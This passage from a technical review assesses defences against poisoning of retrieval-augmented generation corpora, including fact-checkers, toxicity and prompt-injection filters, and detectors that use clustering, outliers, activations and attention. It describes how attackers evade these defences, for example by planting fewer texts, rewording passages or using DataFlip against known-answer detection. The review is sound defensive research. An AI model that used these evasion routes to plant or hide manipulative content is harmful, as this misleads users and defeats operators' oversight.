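$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Among benign passages, 29% of the sentences received a verdict and 37% of those were refuted, so *r* is about 0.11. A benign passage of 20 sentences would be flagged about 90% of the time. Planted passages of the same length would be flagged about 83% or 75% of the time, depending on the side they took. These figures are rough because labels within a passage are unlikely to be fully independent, but they show how quickly small error rates add up in long texts.

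Wu and Saxena conclude that WikiCheck rates the planted passages as at least as factual as the benign ones. That describes the labels accurately, but it doesn't establish that the planted passages are true, because WikiCheck confirmed only about a quarter of the sentences in them and gave no verdict on more than two thirds. Wu and Saxena explain that many of the sentences without a verdict were definitions, descriptions or statements that made sense only in context. Some could still contain errors, even though the language model that wrote them was instructed to be accurate.

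WikiCheck's error rate is another reason for caution. In its makers' test, it gave the right label to 58% of claims, compared with 68% for the best system tested. Most of WikiCheck's mistakes involved the "not enough info" category. The refuted sentences in Wu and Saxena's benign passages also suggest errors. The benign passages in their main dataset are Wikipedia pages. If they used that dataset here, as they did for most of their results, WikiCheck used Wikipedia to refute more than a third of the Wikipedia sentences on which it reached a verdict. Wu and Saxena attribute the refuted labels to missing context and to mistakes by the tool.

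A stronger fact-checker would determine whether more sentences are true or false. If it found errors in the planted passages, it could flag them as false content, but the attacker could then correct the errors. A one-sided passage with accurate facts, like the one about the main street, would still pass.

### Checkers that look for missing context

Human fact-checkers look at what a statement omits. Under PolitiFact's definitions, a journalist might well rate the one-sided main-street passage as half true, since it leaves out the figures for walkers, injuries and pollution. Automated tests often don't cover such omissions. Zeng and colleagues, for example, reduced PolitiFact's scale to true and false, dropping the ratings in between, because it is hard to say what would mislead a model about a half-true claim.

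The claims that He and colleagues used come with a more suitable label, "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking". A checker might not apply it to the main-street passage, because all the evidence agrees that takings fell by 6%. The checker would find a conflict only by also examining the passage's implied claim that the closure has been bad for the town. InFact's smaller questions are meant to cover implied claims as well as stated ones. He and colleagues did not measure how well this works on cherry-picked claims, because they kept only claims that the checkers had supported or refuted.

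Other researchers have built detectors for omissions. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally leaves out details that would significantly change its meaning. Its example is a headline announcing that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for India's digital census, without adding that the government will supply them. The system detects half-truths and rewrites them to be accurate. *SEPSIS* (2023) checks which of the reporter's standard details (who, what, when, where and why) a text leaves out. This check would be little use on the one-sided passage about the main street, which includes what happened, where and since when.

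More recent detectors compare a text with other coverage. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) presents OmiGraph, which links a news article to other reports on the same events. A language model infers what each sentence leaves out relative to those reports and why the writer might have omitted it, and the system uses these inferences to classify the article as misinformation or not. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) points out that OmiGraph reduces each omission to a category. Its detector instead writes out the missing fact as a sentence, so that later steps can use the fact's content as well as its absence.

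Unlike WikiCheck, such a detector could flag that the one-sided passage about the main street omits the fall in injuries from 14 to 5, provided other passages in the corpus report it. The generator could then receive the missing figure along with the passage. This would help the reader even if nobody could tell whether an attacker or a shopkeeper wrote the passage.

Using the same output to block poisoned passages is harder because honest passages can omit the same figures. The shopkeeper's post and a council traffic report that isn't about injuries both leave them out. Wu and Saxena tested only WikiCheck as a fact-checker, so their results do not show how well an omission detector would work on their passages. The detectors described here were built to recognise misinformation in news, and a planted passage with two accurate figures may look unlike the articles they were trained on.

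They also depend on the missing facts being available somewhere. An attacker who fills the collection with passages about lost takings and diverted traffic makes the injury figures less likely to turn up in the comparison. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* includes a version for cases without outside news, in which a language model suggests what an article may have omitted. The model may be able to supply the other side's arguments in a national controversy, but for a street in a small town, it could suggest looking into injuries and still couldn't supply the fact that they fell from 14 to 5.

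## What toxicity classifiers and other text filters catch

Text filters judge a passage by its wording and don't check whether its statements are true. Fact-checking requires a search for evidence, which takes time and often fails, but a filter usually runs in a fraction of a second, so an operator can apply it to every document that enters the corpus. Toxicity classifiers look for abuse, guard models for breaches of a safety policy, instruction detectors for text meant to direct the language model, and perplexity filters for unnatural strings of words.

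### From a text to a toxicity score

For years, most researchers who measured toxicity used Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make ..." (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). Under this definition, a false statement is toxic only if it is also offensive. Perspective gives separate scores for threats, insults, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, severe toxicity excludes milder and possibly harmless uses of strong language.

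Developers build a toxicity classifier by training a neural network on comments that people have labelled toxic or not toxic. The network gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags everything above a chosen threshold, often 0.7. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text.

The score is easy to mistake for a probability. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a set of texts that was half toxic, and few corpora look like that. Suppose that a score *s* really were the probability of toxicity in such a set. In a corpus where a share *π* of the passages is toxic, the probability would be

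$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If 1% of the passages are toxic, a passage that scores 0.7 has about a 2% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has about an 8% chance. An operator therefore has to test a threshold on their own documents.

Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation does not mention. A 512-token chunk of English has roughly 2,000 characters, so an insult in the last three quarters would not affect the score. The operator can split each chunk into shorter pieces, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false positive.

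### How often toxicity classifiers are wrong

*Optimus* (2025), a paper on keeping toxic material out of chatbot training, measured an average F1 score of 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. The paper's own classifier, built on Llama 2 Chat, reached 90.3%. OpenAI has since moved to a newer moderation model, which may do better.

Toxicity classifiers are less accurate when the target is something other than general rudeness. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 for political incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. Toxicity scores also vary with language; one abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

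Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and the false positives they describe follow a pattern:

- In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it names an identity.
- Perspective flags African-American English disproportionately often, as do classifiers built by academics.
- It also over-flags slurs that members of a group have reclaimed for themselves.
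- It labels some counterspeech as hateful. Counterspeech argues against abuse, and often has to quote it.

The review gives no false-positive rates for these groups that an operator could apply to a corpus. Outsiders also cannot trace the causes, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training data.

In a retrieval corpus, such errors would remove useful documents. For example, a council's minutes might quote insults shouted at a public meeting, and a filter could delete the only record of what happened. Hartmann and colleagues point out that filtering training data with Perspective disproportionately removes text by and about some minorities. Filtering a retrieval corpus in the same way would probably have the same effect, so a toxicity filter could make the corpus more one-sided.

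### The end of Perspective and what replaces it

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that researchers can still compare new tools with it. Earlier results were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

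The main alternatives to Perspective also have weaknesses. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it at any time. Other operators now use general-purpose language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, participants recommend them as the replacement.

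All these tools can find open abuse, threats and slurs. Removing such passages is worthwhile even if nobody planted them, since the generator might repeat them. But most false-content poisoning is politely worded. The tone of "25 of the 60 shops have shut for good since the closure" would be acceptable in any newspaper, and so would that of a made-up episode count. Lowering the classifier's threshold would not help, because neither statement is rude.

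Research on RAG sometimes uses "toxicity" more loosely. *SafeRAG* (2025), a security benchmark, includes a toxicity task that uses "soft ads", promotional messages embedded in ordinary text. The benchmark revealed significant weaknesses in retrievers, filters and generators. Soft ads can be polite, so that result does not measure how well a classifier detects abuse.

### Guard models

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Operators supply the policy in the prompt, so they can define harm more precisely than Perspective allows. Guard models usually check the user's question before the system answers it, or the answer before the user sees it.

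Retrieved passages can change these judgments. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,795 harmful questions, retrieving five Wikipedia documents for each. Five models classified every question twice, once alone and once with the documents. The documents were benign, so the label should have stayed the same, but it changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes turned a correct label into a wrong one.

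They also had the models judge answers with and without the documents alongside the question, and 8.4% of the labels changed. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. One document caused most of the effect, and adding more made little difference. Asking the models to reason longer, or warning them about the added context, helped only slightly.

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites these results as showing that Llama Guard changes its judgment in roughly 8–11% of cases, but the averages cover three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss models. Results varied widely. Llama Guard 4 changed its label on 24% of the questions, but when judging answers it changed its label least often of the three Llama Guards.

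The experiment doesn't show whether a guard model can find a poisoned passage, because the models were judging the question or the answer. It does suggest that an operator screening a corpus should have the guard judge each passage separately. Even then, false sales figures for a shopping street would count as safe under a typical safety policy.

### Instruction detectors

Some planted passages contain commands for the language model, an attack researchers call indirect prompt injection. The simplest detectors search for suspicious phrases with regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of characters. Others are neural networks trained on examples of injected and ordinary text.

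Rai compared several detectors on synthetic pairs of questions and retrieved passages. The test set had 311 passages with malicious instructions, 342 safe ones and six borderline cases. A separate test used 120 pairs of passages that share a sentence. In one passage, the sentence is part of ordinary documentation, such as a software manual's advice to delete old files, while in the other it is an attempt to take control of the assistant. The last column shows how often a detector labelled both passages correctly.

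| Detector | Malicious passages flagged | Safe passages flagged | Both halves correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Rai's detector | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt-Guard finds most of the attacks only because it flags most inputs, including harmless ones. Llama Guard, a general safety model, does no better than chance at this task. Rai's detector takes both the question and the passage as input, which helps with the paired sentences. It also has an advantage on this test because the same language model generated its training examples and the test. Rai does not claim that the detector would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

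In known-answer detection, the defender gives a language model a small task with a known answer, such as repeating a code word, and includes the suspect passage in the prompt. If the model fails to return the code word, an instruction in the passage has probably redirected it. Wu and Saxena mention a later attack, DataFlip, that evades this defence by recognising the detection task.

Even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms on the open web. Rai cites a survey by Khodayari and colleagues of 1.2 billion web addresses, which confirmed injected instructions on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 2.6%, Rai's detector would flag about 2,600 ordinary pages for each page with an injection. A simpler precaution is to index only the visible text, which would exclude the roughly 70% of injections found in parts of the page that a browser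 does not display, such as comments in the code.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the tokens in order and assigns a probability *p* to each one, given the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Fluent prose has lower perplexity than a jumble of words. A perplexity filter flags passages whose perplexity is above a threshold.

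A perplexity filter suits attacks that optimise individual words to attract the retriever, because the result is often gibberish. But perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so surrounding the gibberish with normal text lowers the score. Suppose an attacker adds ten garbled tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000, to ordinary text whose tokens each have a probability of one in ten. The perplexity rises from 10 to about 25 in a 50-token passage, but only to about 11 in a 512-token chunk. The operator can score short stretches of text separately, although names, addresses and tables may then look suspicious too.

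Attackers also don't need the gibberish, since PoisonedRAG works nearly as well with the plain question in front of the claim. CorruptRAG's rewritten passages and DenialRAG's passages are fluent prose, so there is no obvious reason for their perplexity to be unusually high.

Perplexity filtering can also miss opinion manipulation. Wu and Saxena report that it failed to catch Topic-FlipRAG, an earlier attack that edits existing documents to push answers towards an opinion. They also used a language model to write their own one-sided passages, and instructed it to make them sound natural.

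### The main-street passages

The following table gives the likely result for each of the four invented passages about the main street. These results are inferred from what each filter looks for, not measured.

| Passage | Toxicity classifier | Guard model | Instruction detector | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Abusive | Flagged | Depends on the policy | Passes | Passes |
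| Instruction | Passes | Depends on the policy | Flagged | Passes |
| One-sided | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The guard model may or may not flag the abusive passage, because many policies define "hate" as attacks on people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Supporting a street closure is not such a characteristic, though a policy against harassment might protect the supporters. The model would flag the instruction passage only if its policy covered attempts to manipulate the assistant.

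An operator who ran all four filters would probably stop the abusive and instruction passages. The false and one-sided passages would get through.

### Do existing tools catch earlier attacks?

Papers on one-sided poisoning often introduce it by contrasting it with older attacks that existing tools can supposedly catch. In the first version of their paper, Wu and Saxena wrote that fact-checking or linguistic analysis "easily detects" false or toxic content. In later versions, they wrote that such content "can often be detected" this way.

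The paper does not test either claim. Wu and Saxena ran WikiCheck only on one-sided and benign passages, and they report no test of a toxicity classifier, even in the appendices. They list false statements, spam-like text with trigger phrases, and injected prompts as the overtly malicious material in earlier attacks. None of these has to be abusive, so a toxicity classifier would be a poor choice for finding them. Published tests of toxicity classifiers on poisoned passages are hard to find, although some may exist.

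The closest evidence on text filters comes from Rai, who ran three instruction detectors on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG. A regular expression flagged none of them, a small language model that Rai had trained as a detector flagged two (0.7%), and the same model without that training flagged 14.3%. The last figure overstates how well the untrained model detects poisoned passages, because it had also flagged 5.9% of the safe passages in the main test.

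These detectors were designed to find commands, not false claims like those in PoisonedRAG's passages, so the result is a poor measure of how well they do their job. It is still evidence against the word "easily". Even saying that linguistic analysis "often" catches fluent false passages is hard to justify, though "often" may be fair for injected commands and garbled text. Rai advises operators worried about planted falsehoods to add a separate fact check.

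## Detectors that compare documents or read the model's internal signals

A fluent falsehood can pass every text filter, and a fact-checker can refute it only with good evidence. Some detectors therefore look for side effects of an attack. Several planted passages about one question may be unusually similar, a single planted passage may differ from the genuine ones around it, and either may change how the generator processes its prompt. Researchers have tested these detectors mainly on attacks meant to produce a particular answer, so most of what follows about one-sided poisoning is inference.

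### Planted passages that resemble one another

An attacker who wants several passages to rank highly for one question and support the same answer will tend to write similar passages. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, use this similarity to clean a corpus before anyone queries it. Their detector, also called CleanBase, works in three steps:

1. It links each document to the ten documents with the most similar embeddings.
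2. It calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the similarities across a sample of these links, and deletes every link that does not exceed *μ* + 2.5*σ*.
3. It flags every group of three or more documents that are all still linked to one another. Mathematicians call such a group a clique.

For example, if the similarities averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, CleanBase would keep only the links above 0.90. Without the second step, CleanBase flagged more than 99% of the benign documents.

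Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase against nine attacks on six document collections. It flagged nearly all the texts that contained plain commands for the generator and 94% of the PoisonedRAG texts written without access to the retriever. On HotpotQA, deleting the flagged documents cut that PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 97% to 6%.

CleanBase's false-positive rate averaged 1.9%. On Natural Questions, it wrongly flagged 1.8% of the documents, or roughly 48,000. If an attacker planted five texts for each of 100 questions, CleanBase would catch about 450 of the 500 and delete more than 100 benign documents for each poisoned one it caught.

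Jin and colleagues argue that these deletions do little harm because other documents contain the same information. Accuracy on ordinary questions did stay almost unchanged. In a harder test, they took documents that CleanBase or one of two rival detectors wrongly flagged, and had a language model write a question about each. The retriever found the right document for 94% of these questions before cleaning and 85% after CleanBase removed the documents it flagged. Many documents in the sample were probably flagged only by a rival that wrongly flags far more documents than CleanBase does, so the drop must be larger for questions about documents that CleanBase itself deletes.

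The team also tested attackers who know how CleanBase works. One attacker used a language model to reword the planted texts to be as different from each other as possible. Another had full access to the retriever and to CleanBase's embedding model, and chose words that kept each text close to the question but far from the other planted texts. The table gives averages over the six collections.

| Attacker | Standard texts missed | Adapted texts missed | Success of adapted attack, no defence | Success of adapted attack, CleanBase |
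|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the retriever | 6% | 20% | 47% | 20% |
| Full access | 34% | 96% | 39% | 37% |

With no defence in place, adapting lowered the first attacker's success rate from 53% to 47% and the second's from 49% to 39%. But CleanBase was almost useless against the attacker with full access.

An attacker can evade CleanBase more simply by planting only one or two texts per question, since CleanBase needs three to form a clique. On a collection of financial documents, reducing the number from five to two lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 42% to 29%. Attacks designed for a single passage, such as CorruptRAG, would avoid this drop.

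CleanBase processed the 57,638 financial documents in one minute and adds no delay when users ask questions. However, operators have to choose the embedding model carefully. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 10% of the PoisonedRAG texts with its default model, 42% with a second and 93% with a third.

TrustRAG looks for similar passages among the few that the retriever has selected. It groups their embeddings using k-means clustering and removes groups that look like an attack. It then compares the wording of the remaining passages and has the language model check them against its own knowledge. In Jin and colleagues' tests, TrustRAG held the average attack success rate to about 9%, the same as CleanBase, but it discarded more useful material. The share of relevant documents that reached the generator on ordinary questions fell from 54% to 45%. TrustRAG also raised the time per question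 from 8.4 to 19.9 seconds.

TrustRAG gives some protection even against a single planted passage, which has no similar passage to cluster with. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted one PoisonedRAG text among ten retrieved passages. With Mistral 7B as the generator, TrustRAG cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 40% to 18%. Much of that reduction probably comes from the model's own knowledge, which would help less with the invented town's main street because the model has no knowledge of it.

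An attacker could write one-sided passages that don't closely resemble each other, such as one about lost takings, another about the parallel street and a third about deliveries. Honest texts can also be nearly identical. If 30 residents sent the council the same template letter against the closure, CleanBase would probably flag all 30, and deleting them would remove a real campaign from the corpus.

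The closest evidence on one-sided arguments comes from ArguAna, one of the six collections, which contains 8,674 arguments on various subjects. CleanBase wrongly flagged only 0.5% to 1.3% of them, so honest arguments seldom form cliques. Planted arguments that varied as much as these would escape detection for the same reason. The texts planted in the test pushed a fixed answer, so the test did not measure how well CleanBase detects one-sided arguments.

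### Planted passages that stand apart

RAGSentinel relies on the opposite assumption, that a planted passage differs from the benign passages around it. It uses a small language model, separate from the generator, to examine the retrieved passages (ten by default).

1. The small model reads the question alone, and then the question with each passage in turn. Each time, RAGSentinel records the model's hidden state, a list of numbers from its last layer, at the point where the answer would begin. The difference between the states with and without a passage is that passage's shift.
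2. RAGSentinel ignores the numbers that barely change and caps unusually large shifts. It then subtracts the average shift, to remove what the passages have in common because they are about the same topic.
3. It finds the geometric median of the adjusted shifts, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all ten. A minority of outliers cannot pull this point far.
4. It scores each passage by how far its shift points away from the median and from its four nearest neighbours.
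5. It removes passages whose scores exceed a cutoff and gives the generator at most five of the rest, starting with the closest to the median.

RAGSentinel flagged 90% to 95% of planted passages and 1% to 6% of benign ones when one passage in ten was planted. Across three generators, three datasets and three attacks, it kept the attack success rate between 3% and 11%, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence.

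The low false-positive rate does not count all the benign passages that are lost. At most five passages reach the generator, so at least four of the nine benign ones are lost even if RAGSentinel flags none of them. This may be why accuracy without an attack fell from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO with Llama 3.1 8B, though it did not fall with Mistral 7B.

Protection weakens well before planted passages become the majority. PoisonedRAG's average success rate across the three datasets rose from 6% with one planted passage to 12% with two, 22% with three and 36% with four.

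Quan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RAGSentinel gives the generator five benign passages and no planted ones. Planted passages must be a minority, the benign shifts must be close together, and the planted shifts must be far from them. How close can be worked out from their definitions. Because step 2 subtracts the average, the ten adjusted shifts add up to zero. With one planted passage whose adjusted shift is *z*, the nine benign shifts therefore average −*z*/9. The theorem requires the length of this average to be more than 10/8 of the largest distance Δ between any two benign shifts, so

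$$\Delta<\frac{8}{10}\cdot\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{9}\approx 0.09\,\lVert z\rVert$$

The proof requires the benign passages to affect the small model in almost the same way. Ordinary search results are rarely that uniform. In the paper's examples, some of the ten passages are relevant and others have nothing to do with the question. An operator also cannot check the proof's conditions without knowing which passages are planted. The filter can still work when those conditions don't hold, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments, not the proof.

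In the worked examples, planted passages score as high as 3.96, but the published formula cannot produce a score above 2. The researchers probably used a slightly different formula.

To test adaptive attackers, Quan and colleagues generated 50 candidate passages per question and planted the one most likely to get past a particular step of the filter. The success rate was between 3% and 11%, compared with 4% to 9% for the standard attack on the same generator. These attackers only chose among ready-made passages, so an attacker who writes passages specifically to evade the filter may do better.

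GRADA, a method that reranks retrieved passages, also relies on planted passages standing apart from a benign majority. CleanBase has the opposite weakness, since it fails when there is only one planted passage, whereas RAGSentinel fails when planted passages are the majority. An operator could run CleanBase on the corpus and RAGSentinel on the retrieved passages, but Jin and colleagues' attacker with full access would probably get past both. After CleanBase had cleaned the corpus, that attacker's texts still filled 70% of the retrieved places on average, which left the genuine passages in the minority.

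Retrieved passages on a contested question may have no single consensus, and a one-sided passage stands out only if the passages around it lean the other way. Suppose nine retrieved passages praise the main-street closure and the tenth is the shopkeeper's honest post about takings. RAGSentinel might well remove the post as an outlier. If the ten were split six to four, keeping the five nearest the centre could remove the smaller side. If an attacker had planted the six, the filter would then discard the genuine evidence that contradicts them.

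### Activations

Other detectors monitor the generator's activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the language model produces as it processes text. This requires access to the model's internals, which operators have for open models but not for most commercial ones.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) records the generator's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer starts. It collects them from examples where the generator read accurate passages and answered correctly, and from examples where the generator read planted passages and gave the attacker's answer. It trains a neural network to place these two groups far apart, then gives each new case the label of the nearest of 100 labelled examples.

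Across five generators and three datasets, RevPRAG detected 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers, with false-positive rates of 0.1% to 7%. When only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, it still detected 97% to 99% of poisoned answers, with false-positive rates of 2% to 5%. Classifying an answer took about two milliseconds, but the operator first has to collect labelled attacks and train the network.

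These figures measure how well successful attacks can be told apart from correct answers. Generators also make innocent mistakes, such as relying on an outdated document, but the benign group included no such answers. An operator would see more varied cases and might get more false alarms. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their code may help attackers adapt to it.

A later comparison in *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) was much less favourable to RevPRAG. It reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.71 and 0.75 on three datasets, including HotpotQA, where RevPRAG's own paper had reported some of its high detection rates. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned case a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Part of the gap may arise because Ren and colleagues included attacks that failed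 to change the answer, whereas RevPRAG's designers counted a case as poisoned only if the attack succeeded.

Tan and colleagues also tested 3,000 open-ended questions, such as how to make a relationship last, and detected at least 98% of the poisoned answers. These questions are closer to questions of opinion, but the attacker still had a target response for each one, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer closely resembled that target. The test did not cover answers that merely lean further to one side.

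There is no obvious reason for a model's activations to show that someone planted a true passage. A similar network trained on balanced and one-sided sets of passages might learn to recognise one-sidedness, but it would presumably also flag an honest set of objections to the main-street closure.

### Attention to single documents

As a language model writes each token, it gives more weight to some parts of the prompt than to others. These weights are called attention. Ren and colleagues found that attention tends to concentrate on planted documents, and they built a detector called D-SCAN to measure this. For each document, D-SCAN adds up the attention from all the tokens in the answer and divides the total by the document's length. It then converts the results into shares *w* that sum to 1 and calculates their entropy:

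$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\ln w_k$$

Entropy is highest when the shares are equal. Five documents with 20% each give 1.61, while one with 60% and four with 10% each give 1.23. D-SCAN feeds this and similar measures into a simple classifier trained on clean and poisoned examples.

In the tests, the retriever supplied five documents, and for the poisoned cases the team replaced two of them with PoisonedRAG texts. The table shows the AUC for each method.

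| Method | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Asking Qwen2.5 7B directly | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Asking Qwen3 30B directly | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The best version of D-SCAN needs ten answers to every question, which takes a lot of computation. With one answer, it only modestly outperforms a small model that simply judges the material. Ren and colleagues also don't report the false-positive rate at a usable threshold, which an AUC does not give, and they report no test against an attacker who tries to spread the attention.

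Their data show that the generator's confidence is a poor warning sign. Its confidence was higher for poisoned answers than for clean ones, and poisoning also made its answers more consistent when the same question was repeated. D-SCAN could also detect attacks that had failed to change the answer, so an operator could learn of an attempt before it harmed anyone.

Attention may concentrate on PoisonedRAG texts partly because of how they are written. They repeat the question and state an answer outright, and a council report that did the same might draw just as much attention. One-sided poisoning does not require a dominant passage, because the attacker may want only to shift the emphasis of an answer that still uses every source. If all five retrieved passages oppose the main-street closure, the generator could spread its attention evenly among them, and the entropy would look normal.

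### Words that drive the answer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for influential words that recur across the retrieved passages. Their detector, TRACE, measures how strongly a small change to each token's embedding would affect the probability that the generator begins with "Yes, the answer is:". For a token embedding *x* and this opening *y*, the influence is the length of the gradient:

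$$\text{influence}(x)=\lVert\nabla_x\ln P(y\mid\text{passage})\rVert$$

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that recur in several passages. It then finds which tokens most influence the generator to produce each phrase. If any of these tokens also recur in enough passages, TRACE flags the whole set.

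Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six open models, with five PoisonedRAG texts planted for each question. They report detection rates above 90% for nearly all models and false-positive rates below 10%, but these two results come from different settings. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged about 13% of clean ones. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, TRACE's final list contained part of the attacker's target answer in about 90% of cases. The balanced setting requires a phrase to recur in four of the five passages, so a single planted passage would normally go undetected.

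In the same paper, Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on honest texts that agree. They selected 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and ran TRACE on each with three generators. It wrongly flagged these sets 39% of the time, compared with 13% for ordinary clean sets. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with how the method works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE does not determine whether agreement is benign or malicious.

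That is a serious weakness for questions of opinion, since people on the same side often use the same arguments. If four shopkeepers independently write that takings have fallen, "takings" could become a recurrent influential word and raise the same alarm as four planted passages. An attacker who plants one-sided passages could also avoid the alarm by making a different point in each, because the attack does not depend on repeating one short answer.

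### Separate answers and a vote

RobustRAG has the generator answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, for example by counting their keywords. A planted passage can therefore change only the answer generated from it.

A plain vote shows why this helps. Suppose that *a* benign passages lead to the correct answer, *b* lead to the attacker's answer by mistake, and the attacker plants *m* more. The correct answer is certain to win if

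$$a>b+m$$

With five correct answers and no mistakes, for example, four planted passages would not be enough to win. RobustRAG's actual rules are more elaborate. According to Quan and colleagues, RobustRAG comes with a proof that the answer stays accurate if the number of planted passages is below a limit, even if the attacker knows the defence. The proof cannot help when too few benign passages answer the question.

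Quan and colleagues used Mistral 7B to compare RobustRAG with the two filters, with ten retrieved passages per question and 100 questions per dataset. "Accuracy" is the share of correct answers without an attack, and "attack" is the attack's success rate when one of the ten passages is a PoisonedRAG text.

| Defence | Natural Questions: accuracy | Attack | HotpotQA: accuracy | Attack | MS-MARCO: accuracy | Attack |
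|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 40% | 73% | 60% | 82% | 34% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 18% | 68% | 17% | 77% | 14% |
| RobustRAG | 64% | 11% | 57% | 30% | 87% | 3% |
| RAGSentinel | 69% | 4% | 68% | 9% | 82% | 5% |

With one planted passage out of ten, the attack still succeeded against RobustRAG on 30% of the HotpotQA questions, so RobustRAG's guarantee evidently does not cover every question. HotpotQA questions need facts from several documents, so a benign passage read alone often cannot answer one, while the planted passage states the attacker's answer outright. RobustRAG is also slow because it runs the generator once for every passage, taking about three times as long per question as RAGSentinel.

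Unlike the detectors, RobustRAG does not depend on a trace of the attack, so its limit on each passage's influence should apply to true passages as well as false ones. But a guarantee of an accurate answer means little when several answers are defensible. Suppose six separate answers favour keeping the main street closed and four favour reopening it. If two planted passages displace two of the six, the recommendation flips to reopening, six to four. Reporting the split would at least show readers that the question is contested. Because RobustRAG reads each passage alone, the generator also cannot weigh the fall in injuries against the lost takings unless one passage contains both.

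### Tracing passages after an incident

An operator can also investigate after a user reports a suspicious answer. RAGForensics uses a language model to examine the passages for signs that they caused the reported answer. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, which used PoisonedRAG attacks on three generators, RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% of the attacks and TRACE detected 95% to 100%. TRACE ran at its most lenient setting, and Chen and colleagues give no false-positive rates for the comparison. RAGForensics took 5 to 17 seconds per question, and TRACE took 1 to 9. The delay matters less for an investigation than for a check on every question, but an investigation starts only after someone doubts an answer.

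Users are less likely to report a slanted answer, since every statement in it may be true. If a resident complained about the answer on the main street, the operator could remove one retrieved passage at a time, regenerate the answer and compare how slanted each version is. This might identify the one-sided passage as the cause, but the operator would still need upload records or account histories to find out who added it and why.

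## What makes a truthful passage biased, and why it is hard to identify

A writer can mislead people using only true statements, by choosing which facts to report, how much space to give them and which words to use. Psychologists and communication researchers have long studied these choices, mostly in negotiations and the news. Some of the choices are visible in the passage itself, but others show up only when someone compares it with outside facts, which makes them much harder to detect.

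### Selection and emphasis

Selecting some facts means omitting others. The one-sided passage about the main street includes both facts against the closure and omits all three in favour of it.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measure selection and four related choices. Their benchmark contains 160 invented decisions, such as whether a family should join a health insurance plan. Each comes with three facts in favour and three against, all true by stipulation. A language model summarises the six facts twice, first with neutral instructions and then in a role with a goal, such as getting more families to enrol. Because the facts stay the same, the comparison shows how the goal changes their presentation. The selection score is

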